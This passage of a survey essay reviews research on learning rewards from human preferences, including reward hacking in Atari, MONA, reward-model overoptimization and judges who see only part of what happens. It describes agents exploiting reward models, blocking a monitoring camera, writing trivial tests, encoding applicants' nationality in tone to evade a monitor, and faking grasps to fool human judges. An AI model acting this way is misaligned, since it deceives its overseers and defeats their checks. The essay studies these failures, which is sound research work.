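In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had developed alongside them, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step might be expected to speed up learning.

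The agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Early in training, the predicted reward and the true score moved together. Then the agent discovered behavior that the reward model overrated, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. As with the endless Pong volleys of 2017, human error was not the cause, because the comparisons used to train these reward models were synthetic.

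The loopholes arose partly because the reward model assigned reward to the wrong steps. A comparison shows which 25-step clip the judge prefers but not which step made it better. Suppose picking up a key earns a point. The model can predict the judge's choices well by giving 0.04 points to each of the 25 screens around the pickup, instead of one point to the pickup itself. An agent that can linger on one of those screens for 1,000 steps will then collect 40 points of predicted reward without touching the key. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they thought the mismatch over short intervals made some games exploitable.

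This changes what the original successes show, because an agent can play well even if its reward model would mislead any other agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using the simulated Half-Cheetah robot and synthetic labels. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between batches of comparisons. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents that learned from its finished reward model ran worse. This is probably because the skilled agent produced almost only good clips, so its reward model was trained on few examples of the clumsy behavior every new agent starts with.

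McKinney and colleagues conclude that a method with this weakness does not really learn a reward function, and at most uses one as a temporary aid in training a particular policy. If they are right, a well-behaved 2017 agent is weak evidence that its reward model contained a usable description of what people wanted. However, they tested only simple environments, and the failures depended on details of the training setup. In a small grid world, new agents often failed when trained on a single reward model but did as well as the original agent when trained on the average of five models.

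Some learned rewards still work when they are reused. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. Longer training improved the results in a pandemic-control simulation, but in a blood-glucose task, the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

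### Why continuing feedback repaired the loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. With online feedback, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. Once an exploit took up a noticeable part of the agent's play, it appeared in the clips. The judge preferred other clips, the reward model lowered the exploit's value, and the agent stopped using it. They concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games.

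This repair works only if the exploit appears in the clips. The schedule reduced the rate of comparisons during training from roughly 50 pairs per 100,000 steps to about five, so by the end ten clips represented nearly two hours of play. At that rate, an exploit that filled a fifth of the agent's time would appear in about two of the ten clips, but one visible in only one clip out of 1,000 would appear about once in 10 million steps. That is good enough for Atari, where exploits that greatly raise the reward usually involve repeated behavior, but it could easily miss rare actions with large consequences.

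The judge must also recognize the exploit as bad. This was guaranteed in the runs with synthetic labels, because the score was the judge. The agent must also not hide what it is doing, and the Atari agents were not capable of such concealment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it can gain by manipulating the person who gives the feedback. An agent that plans around correction in this way would exploit the feedback meant to correct it.

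Finally, any harm from an exploit has to be tolerable until feedback corrects it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that builds on the Atari results, describes such feedback as purely reactive, because people can only judge outcomes that have already occurred. In a simulator, waiting for those outcomes does no harm. The agenda proposes also asking people about hypothetical situations, so that the reward model is accurate about things the agent has never done, but it concedes that generating realistic hypotheticals might be very difficult. It also says that the approach's greatest weakness may be the open question of whether better reward models can overcome such exploits in practice.

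Experiments with language models suggest that repeated correction is less effective when the policy has more ways to exploit a reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model over four rounds of preference learning, collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model in each round. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges. In the first round, a policy that moved far enough from its starting point ended with a true score below zero. Later rounds prevented this collapse, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

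The most reliable procedure was to discard the policy after each round and start again from the model that had only imitated human text. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from early exploitation, even with a better reward model. Developers who train an agent from scratch have no such model to return to. They can restart from random weights, which removes the bad behavior along with every skill the agent has learned, or they can keep training the current policy and hope to correct it. Correction did work in Atari, so the difficulty Wolf and colleagues found is not universal, but their results show that a human prior can be useful as a restarting point as well as an aid to exploration.

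### Separating the method from the judges

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four reasons why an agent might get a low score:

- The reward model does not fit the comparisons.
- The policy fails to maximize the predicted reward.
- Judges make mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong clip.
- Judges want something different from what the score measures.

Only the last two depend on people, and synthetic labels remove both.

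With synthetic labels, the learned reward tracked the true score reasonably well in most games, so Ibarz and colleagues largely rule out a reward model that doesn't fit its data. But even a model that fits every comparison can lack information about how much better one clip is than another, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface from time to time. The agents never learned to surface. They earned more by staying down and shooting until they died, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than another hit. They scored about 500, against 12,400 for agents trained on the true score.

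These agents had perfect labels and demonstrations, so neither poor judgment nor the lack of a human prior explains their weak result on Seaquest. The setup probably made the result worse, because the signal that a game was over had been replaced with a penalty that turned out to be too small. As the researchers point out, the comparison with agents trained on the true score is also somewhat unfair, because agents trained on preference comparisons received feedback on less than 1% of their steps.

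Human judges' labels worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The judges' error rate was between 5% and 10%. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so labeling errors explain part of the failure there.

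The rest came from judges who were trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose to get an easy hit after the restart. The agent was pursuing the goal that the judges' choices had conveyed, but the judges wanted it to win.

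The judges also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. A human pupil would understand that this praise was for making progress, but the reward model received only the last four frames of the game and learned to reward what they showed. An agent trained on it could earn the same reward repeatedly by staying near a promising spot. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits" and found agents stuck in them, repeating fruitless behavior.

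In 2017, judges had also rewarded partial progress in Enduro, favouring any progress towards passing another car, and it had helped. This may be because an Enduro player can keep making progress by driving well, whereas a player in a maze of rooms has to leave each promising spot to reach the next one. Rewarding partial progress is risky in either game unless somebody checks how the agent responds.

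The 2018 results on Qbert cast doubt on the suspicion that the 2017 agent trained by people failed at the game because short clips confuse judges. The 2018 judges missed some details, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two. But over longer stretches of play, the reward model learned from their answers matched the score well, and the agent did about as well as it did with synthetic labels. Human judgment of short clips was good enough for Qbert once the rest of the training worked. The 2018 agent had both demonstrations and a different learning algorithm, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

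The results with human judges have the same weakness as those from 2017. Ibarz and colleagues had only one such run for each game and schedule, and scores in games like Breakout vary a lot between runs.

### Giving game agents a human prior first

Later work on games has mostly moved towards giving agents more prior knowledge from human data. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024, revised December 2025), Jelley, Cao and colleagues argue that developers should train game agents in the same order as language models, first to imitate a large body of human behavior, then to imitate a smaller set of good examples, and only then to learn from preferences. They think modern 3D games are so large that learning from scratch is usually infeasible, even with a clearly defined goal.

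They tested this in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. Players begin on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that would always choose the same jumppad.

An agent that explored at random never reached any of the three jumppads. An agent that had imitated 9,875 hours of human play reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts, and further training on 300 successful runs picked from the same recordings raised this to 89%. It still used all three jumppads, as people do. The researchers then ranked recordings of its runs with a program that favored one chosen jumppad, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. About 100 comparisons were enough for the model to predict over 90% of the program's preferences. After further training on that reward, the agent went to the chosen jumppad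 nearly every time.

The agent learned to cross the island by imitating people, and preference training then selected among the behaviors it already had. Jelley and colleagues point out that imitation also copies novice and malicious players, so a prior drawn from real people includes unwanted behavior. Imitation can also make some goals harder to reach. Training the agent to use the left jumppad was easy, but training it to use the right one stalled at around 40%. The 300 example runs had narrowed its behavior so much that it almost never went right when it started on the right-hand side of the island, so the reward had little to reinforce. An extra round of imitation, using only the runs that the reward model rated highest, solved the problem.

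Their experiment also suggests that a prior can help a reward model interpret preferences correctly. One version of the reward model processed the screen with the imitation-trained agent's network, and another used a random, untrained transformation of the image. When the goal was the right jumppad, the untrained version got worse with more comparisons, until it predicted only about 20% of preferences correctly. Most successful runs to the right had started from the same place, and Jelley and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to favor short runs from that place instead of runs to the right. The version built on the agent's network did not make this mistake. But any well-trained network might have done better than a random one, so the advantage may not come from imitating humans.

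"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" had already raised a more ambitious version of this idea. It suggested that an agent that has learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to learn what people want, while an agent without human-like biases might solve its tasks in surprising or undesirable ways. Jelley and colleagues could not test this with a choice between three jumppads, and they never tried preference learning on an agent that had not first imitated people. The variant closest to their full recipe skipped the 9,875 hours but kept the 300 example runs. It did worse than the full recipe with the left jumppad and better with the right one.

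## Later experiments with longer tasks, vaguer goals and stronger agents

The agents of 2017 and 2018 were weak, and a judge could usually see within two seconds whether they were doing well. Later experiments use stronger agents or tasks that take longer to judge, mostly changing one condition at a time, and often use a program in place of the human judge.

### Harm that appears after a clip ends

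Suppose a warehouse robot is learning to stack boxes, and a judge compares two two-second clips. In clip A, the robot sets a heavy box on top of a light one and turns to fetch the next. In clip B, it puts the heavy box on the floor, which takes longer, and the clip ends before it turns around. The judge prefers A because the robot got more done. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model might assign A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, which implies a 73% chance that the judge prefers A. Ten minutes later, the light box gives way and the stack collapses. The collapse doesn't change either total, because each total only includes rewards for the steps within its clip.

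Preference learning can still register the collapse in two ways. A judge who knows about boxes may foresee it and choose B, although the 2017 instructions left little room for such foresight. Or the fallen boxes may appear in a later clip, which the judge marks down, and the reward model learns that fallen boxes are bad. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to connect the low reward with something the robot did ten minutes earlier. With the 2017 Atari settings (15 steps per second and a 1% discount per step), a reward one minute away counts for 0.99^900, or about one ten-thousandth, of an immediate reward, and a reward ten minutes away counts for practically nothing.

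Longer clips would help, but comparing 5,500 pairs of ten-minute clips would take a judge more than 900 hours, even watching both clips of a pair at once. The 2017 judges needed about five hours per game. Developers could instead discount future rewards less, so that the agent plans further ahead. But a robot that plans ten minutes ahead can keep fallen boxes out of the clips by stacking well or by stacking badly off camera, and the reward model may give both the same reward.

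### Giving the overseer the foresight instead of the agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which shortens the agent's horizon and leaves the overseer to judge long-term consequences. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through at least two steps, each necessary but none sufficient alone. An example would be an agent that hides badly stacked boxes and then collects reward for a tidy-looking warehouse.

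In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action that maximizes

reward now + discounted rewards from all later steps.

Under MONA, it favors the action that maximizes

reward now + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a future payoff that the overseer did not foresee and like. It can still learn long tasks, because the overseer approves of steps that lead somewhere.

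The longest tasks in their experiments took place on a small grid, usually four squares by four, where an agent pushes boxes into a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With two boxes on the grid, the agent can push one into the camera's line of sight to block it, push the other into the hole unobserved, and then push in the first. An agent that follows the intended solution in 10 steps earns 0.90, while one that completes the trick in 30 steps earns 1.70. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so only an agent that counts later rewards has a reason to do it.

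Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's best policy for every horizon from one step to the whole episode. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent put one box in the hole and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with large errors it did well without cheating at some horizon. They also trained neural networks by trial and error, ten times with each method. Ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on the intended behavior, even when the networks started out always cheating.

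These agents had never imitated anyone, so the exploit depended on how far ahead they optimized, and removing it did not require a human prior. However, the approval came from a program that had already solved the puzzle under the correct reward, not from a human overseer. The gridworld therefore shows what MONA can do when the overseer has a fairly good idea of which moves are right.

The same paper also tests agents that have a human prior. In one task, a Gemini language model first wrote ten tests for a small program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that passed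 far more of the researchers' hidden tests. The setting is less natural because the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

In the other task, the model summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them from its summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and then to base its decisions on that tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned reward. The model still avoided mentioning it and still encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began. If so, a habit from the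 human prior persisted even though the reward favored dropping it, but the habit did not prevent the covert discrimination.

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition collect less reward than one that optimizes over the full horizon, though it need not do worse than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy collects at least as much reward as the expert. But an agent cannot easily learn a plan whose merit nobody can see beforehand. Their example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Using MONA would therefore remove part of the appeal of agents meant to discover what people do not know, such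 as those Ineffable Intelligence plans to build.

A model trained with MONA can also still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected outputs. The protection also requires that approval not depend on results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the decision of a second, fixed copy of the model, the trained model learned to sway that copy through the tone of its summaries. The researchers do not recommend MONA for present systems, where they think monitoring and correcting exploits is still enough.

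### Goals that nobody can write down

The backflip was hard to express as a formula but easy to recognize. Tasks such as building a house in the style of a village have many acceptable outcomes and many ways to go wrong. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set agents four such tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen, and build a village house. In the house task, the agent had 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps, to build a house that fit the village, without damaging anything, and finish with a short tour.

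None of the tasks came with a reward function. The organizers supplied recordings of people doing each task, and teams could use any method they liked. Human judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A rating system turned these choices into scores, which the organizers rescaled so that 0 was roughly the average score.

All three winning teams of 2021 relied on imitation, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. The first-place team, KAIROS, combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy that imitated human players, and switched between them using a classifier trained on about 82,000 labeled images. The second-place team used only imitation.

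The third team, NotYourRL, is the most informative because it started from the method of Ibarz and colleagues. It ran out of time to collect human judgments, so it generated comparisons by rule: human clips beat agent clips, agent clips beat random ones, and later clips beat earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these comparisons correctly in every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the reward model and submitted a policy trained only to imitate people. A reward model can evidently learn to distinguish human players from clumsy agents without learning what makes a good waterfall. Shah and colleagues expected real human feedback to work better.

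In 2022, the organizers also gave every team more than 600 hours of task demonstrations and a policy that OpenAI had trained to imitate Minecraft videos. They wanted to see whether human feedback could refine the policy's general skill, as it does for language models. The table shows some of the results from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

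| Player | Main method | House | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two expert people | | 2.34 and 2.28 | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | Scripts, image detectors, imitation | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with extra weight on rare actions | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organizers' baseline | Imitation | −0.42 | −0.32 |
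| KAIROS | Imitation combined with human comparisons | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation followed by a preference-based reward model | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The best agent, built by the team GoUp, was about one point better than the imitation baseline and about one and a half points worse than the human players. Its lead came largely from knowledge that the team coded by hand. GoUp wrote fixed sequences of actions for putting up pillars, walls and doors, and used the learned components mainly to move around and to recognize animals, caves and flat ground. The two teams that used preference learning did slightly worse than the imitation baseline on average, although both did slightly better than it on the house task. Both received research prizes for following the spirit of the competition.

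This result is discouraging for preference learning on vague goals, but the test was small. The organizers retrained the finalists' agents on one graphics processor for up to four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. That is about half as much feedback per task as the 2017 judges gave each Atari game. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort making incompatible software work together. An attempt with more funding might have done much better.

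The comparisons were probably less informative than in Atari. The people evaluating the finished agents called 80% of pairs a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. When both agents wander about a village and neither builds anything, a judge has no basis for choosing. Imitation eased this problem by teaching every 2022 agent to get around the Minecraft world. None of the six winning agents tried to learn this starting from random key presses. Milani and colleagues observed that the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

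### Stronger agents and a wrong reward

The 2017 inference extends results from weak agents to strong ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how agents trained on a mistaken reward behave as they become more capable. They wrote nine slightly wrong reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the wrong reward and measured them on the right one. To make agents more capable, they enlarged the networks, in some cases ten-thousandfold, trained the agents for longer, or gave them finer control or better observations.

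In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became better at earning the wrong reward. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, where the agents switched to a different strategy.

In one of the traffic tasks, for example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys for everyone, and they reward high average speed as a plausible proxy. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Suppose there are 20 cars. If they all drive at 27 meters per second after a merge, the average speed is 27. If one car stands still and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5. Stopping therefore earns more reward, even though the car on the ramp never finishes its journey.

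Someone who had tested only the small networks would have seen a well-behaved car and a reward function that appeared to work. Checking the reward function on ordinary behavior could also have been reassuring, because the wrong and right rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases. This is direct evidence against using a weak agent's success to predict a strong agent's.

More capability did not always make results worse. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, but the true measure was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, though, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive forever.

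Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand and never corrected them during training. With online feedback, a judge would have seen a car parked on a ramp and preferred almost any other clip, and the exploit would probably have disappeared as the Atari exploits did. The abrupt changes matter more where such correction fails or comes too late. Pan and colleagues propose detecting them automatically by comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate skill, which requires already having a policy that can be trusted.

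### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even when the reward is correct, an agent can learn a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

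Better judges would not have prevented this. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, moving toward the coin also means moving toward the end. A judge who cares only about coins will therefore choose the same clips as one who cares only about moving right, and a reward model fitted to their answers cannot distinguish the two goals. Continuing feedback helps only once the agent plays a level where the goals conflict.

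Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, and the agents then went for it more often in the test, but not every time. This remedy also requires the designers to guess which accidental regularity the agent might learn to rely on. That regularity is easy to see in CoinRun. For an agent that runs a company's computer systems, it might be that its overseers were always able to switch it off during training, and nobody can safely vary that.

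Agents may be more likely to make this kind of error when they lack human background knowledge. Most people would guess that the goal is to get the coin, because they know what coins are for in other games. An agent trained only on CoinRun doesn't know this. The experiment did not compare agents with and without such knowledge, so this explanation is speculative.

### How much optimization a reward model can take

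In the 2018 experiments with frozen reward models, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. With language models, researchers could measure how this happens as a policy moves gradually away from its starting point.

Stiennon and colleagues, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), trained language models to write summaries that people would prefer. They repeated the training with stronger and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the results. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some summaries produced under the weakest penalties were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model apparently rated highly. A human judge would have rejected these summaries immediately, so the error was in the reward model's prediction of human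 judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a formula describing overoptimization. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimized language models against those smaller models.

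The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This changes the distribution of answers without any further training. The KL divergence from the original model, the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the answers chosen, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10. Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence as their measure of distance, d, and found that the true reward follows

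R = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how quickly further optimization cancels the gain. The starting policy has R = 0 by definition. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It then falls, returning to zero at d = 10, where the policy is no better than it was at the start, and beyond that the policy is worse. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

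These values of α and β only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

A better reward model has a smaller β. Halving β in the example moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues found that β shrank smoothly as they enlarged the reward model. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. They found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this as a gap in their results.

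For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies this formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula fits well there too, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than any particular equation for it.

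The reinforcement learning formula also suggests why continuing feedback helped in Atari. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a fresh reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the true reward is higher than with a single stage by β × d × log k. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but the diminishing returns match what Wolf and colleagues later saw over four rounds.

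The model that defined the true reward also made the comparisons, so these results include no human error. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. People also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and any loss from that would add to the loss in the formula.

Gao and colleagues' findings on stronger policies seem to contradict those of Pan and colleagues. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. But they compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, whereas Pan and colleagues varied size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. The starting points also differed, because Gao and colleagues began with pretrained policies. They suggest that a larger pretrained policy may model human demonstrations more accurately. If that is the reason, the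 result is encouraging for language models but has no clear bearing on an agent that has no demonstrations to model. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### What an agent trained from scratch could stay close to

Developers can make use of the hump when they train a language model. The starting policy already writes sensible text, modest optimization improves it, and they can stop before the decline. One way to stop is to add a KL penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like ending training early and did not yield a higher true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, although they caution that this may depend on their settings.

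Developers can learn almost nothing from the same measure about an agent that started at random. If an Atari agent starts by choosing among 18 actions with equal probability, any policy that always takes the same action on a given screen has a KL divergence from it of log 18, or about 2.9, per step. Over 1,000 steps that adds up to about 2,900, which makes d about 54. The distance is the same whether the policy plays the game perfectly or spends all 1,000 steps lingering on a screen the reward model overrates, so a penalty on distance would discourage both equally.

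Distance from a pretrained model is more informative, because human writers seldom put strings such as "pls halp???" in a summary. It is still a crude guide because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard the action is to supervise. For example, changing one digit in a drug dose barely increases a language model's distance from the pretrained model, even if the new dose is dangerous.

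Recent control experiments have not settled the problem. The agents in the MONA gridworld had a nearly ideal overseer and only 16 squares to move in. In the 2025 work on repairing faulty reward functions, a repaired reward sometimes failed when training ran longer. Neither experiment was close to a test of a capable agent learning long, vaguely defined tasks from human judges.

Developers who train from scratch could save a copy of an agent once it behaves acceptably, then penalize further training for moving away from that copy. The distance would again be meaningful, but the saved copy would have learned its behavior from the same reward model that the penalty is supposed to guard against. A CoinRun agent saved before anyone moved the coin would have seemed like an excellent baseline, even though it had not learned to pursue the coin.

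## Evidence on whether human judgment or the training method sets the limit

In most Atari games, agents learned about as much from human comparisons as from synthetic labels, so those experiments provide little evidence about what happens when judges are badly mistaken. OpenAI's 2017 blog post describes such a case, in which people judged recordings of a simulated robot being trained to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

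The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easy for the judges to estimate depth. The lines changed what the judges could see, and OpenAI mentions no change to the learning algorithm. This fits OpenAI's warning that the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition".

Some of the robot's early movements probably lined its hand up with the object from the camera's point of view, the judges preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. A weak agent can therefore mislead its judges without knowing that anyone is watching or being able to plan a deception, as long as an easy behavior looks the same as a hard one.

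This is an anecdote, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often the trick appeared before or after the repair. The repair also depended on someone discovering that the hand was empty, which is easy in a simulator, where a researcher can look from another angle or read the positions of the hand and the object.

### Whether a human prior protects the judges

Zack M. Davis and John Wentworth, who both write about AI alignment, argued about the robot hand in an online exchange between two invented characters. Davis wrote as Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods, and Wentworth as Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster.

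Simplicia stresses that the hand learned by reinforcement learning from scratch. The algorithm happened to find a movement that looked good, and the reward model failed to distinguish it from a real grasp. She expects this problem to get worse as policies become more capable, and says she would be very nervous about powerful general systems built by reinforcement learning alone. She is more hopeful about language models, because the KL penalty keeps them near a human prior that she considers safe. She admits that such a model will tend to give answers its raters want to hear. But she thinks this is much less dangerous than a model that threatens or bribes its raters, which would depart far from its starting policy.

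Wentworth replies that a prior learned from the internet may make judges' errors easier to exploit. Human text is full of persuasion, flattery and trickery, and a model that predicts people well can predict their mistakes. He does not expect threats or bribes, because they work badly. He recalls a Boy Scout exercise in which each participant had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a dollar, and Wentworth by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise had ended.

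The failures he does expect are hard to notice. If raters share a false belief, they will reward a model for repeating it, even if the papers that refute it were in the model's training data. If raters have no time to look up citations, they will reward answers with impressive citations, including invented ones. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because a confident falsehood with a citation is quite ordinary text.

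Wentworth also objects to the evidence Simplicia cited from the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, in which people liked the summaries better after moderate training and worse after too much. People made the comparisons used in training and also judged the resulting summaries. If they consistently overlook a certain kind of error, they will overlook it in the final test too, and the summaries will seem to have improved. To detect such errors, researchers need a standard of correctness better than the training labels.

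Neither of them measures how much a human prior helps or hurts, and without that measurement the argument about language models stays open. On agents trained from scratch, their exchange leans toward concern, since even the more optimistic character says she would be nervous about them. By Wentworth's argument, such agents may have one small advantage, because they would start out ignorant of human weaknesses, but the robot hand was just as ignorant and found a weakness by trial and error.

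### Judges who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what preference learning does when judges have an incomplete view. They assume that the judges want the right thing and choose between clips by essentially the same formula as in 2017. But the judges cannot observe everything that happened, so they have to guess the rest. A judge's estimate of how good a recording is then becomes

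judged return = sum, over every course of events that might have occurred, of (the probability the judge gives it after watching) × (its true return).

If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always look the same to the judge, the reward model learns the judged return exactly, up to a constant. Training then produces the policy with the highest judged return, which may not be the one with the highest true return.

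Suppose the robot hand can follow one of two policies. The gripping policy picks up the object in 60% of attempts and looks successful in exactly those attempts. The hovering policy never picks up the object but looks successful in 90% of attempts. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, but the judges count every attempt that looks successful as a real grasp.

| Policy | True return | Judged return | Overestimate |
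|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hovering | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a judge compares one random clip from each policy. Only the hovering clip looks successful in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and only the gripping clip does in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. The other pairs are ties. Hovering therefore wins six times as often as gripping, and a learner that fits these judgments perfectly will choose hovering, even though it never succeeds. Collecting more comparisons would only strengthen the evidence for that choice.

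General suspicion doesn't help either. If the judges assume that a quarter of all apparent grasps are fake, the judged return falls to 0.45 for real grasping and 0.675 for hovering, so hovering still ranks higher. Depth lines do help if they expose enough of the fake grasps. If they expose a fraction c, the judged return of hovering falls to 0.9 × (1 − c), which is below the 0.6 for real grasping when c is greater than one third. Further training would then favor any fakes that the lines don't expose.

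Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if judges overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best policy, and it earns a higher judged return as a result. The agent need not intend to deceive. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which an agent gives up true return to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, an agent that installs software may print a long log the user does not want, because a suspicious user would take a silent success to mean the agent had done nothing.

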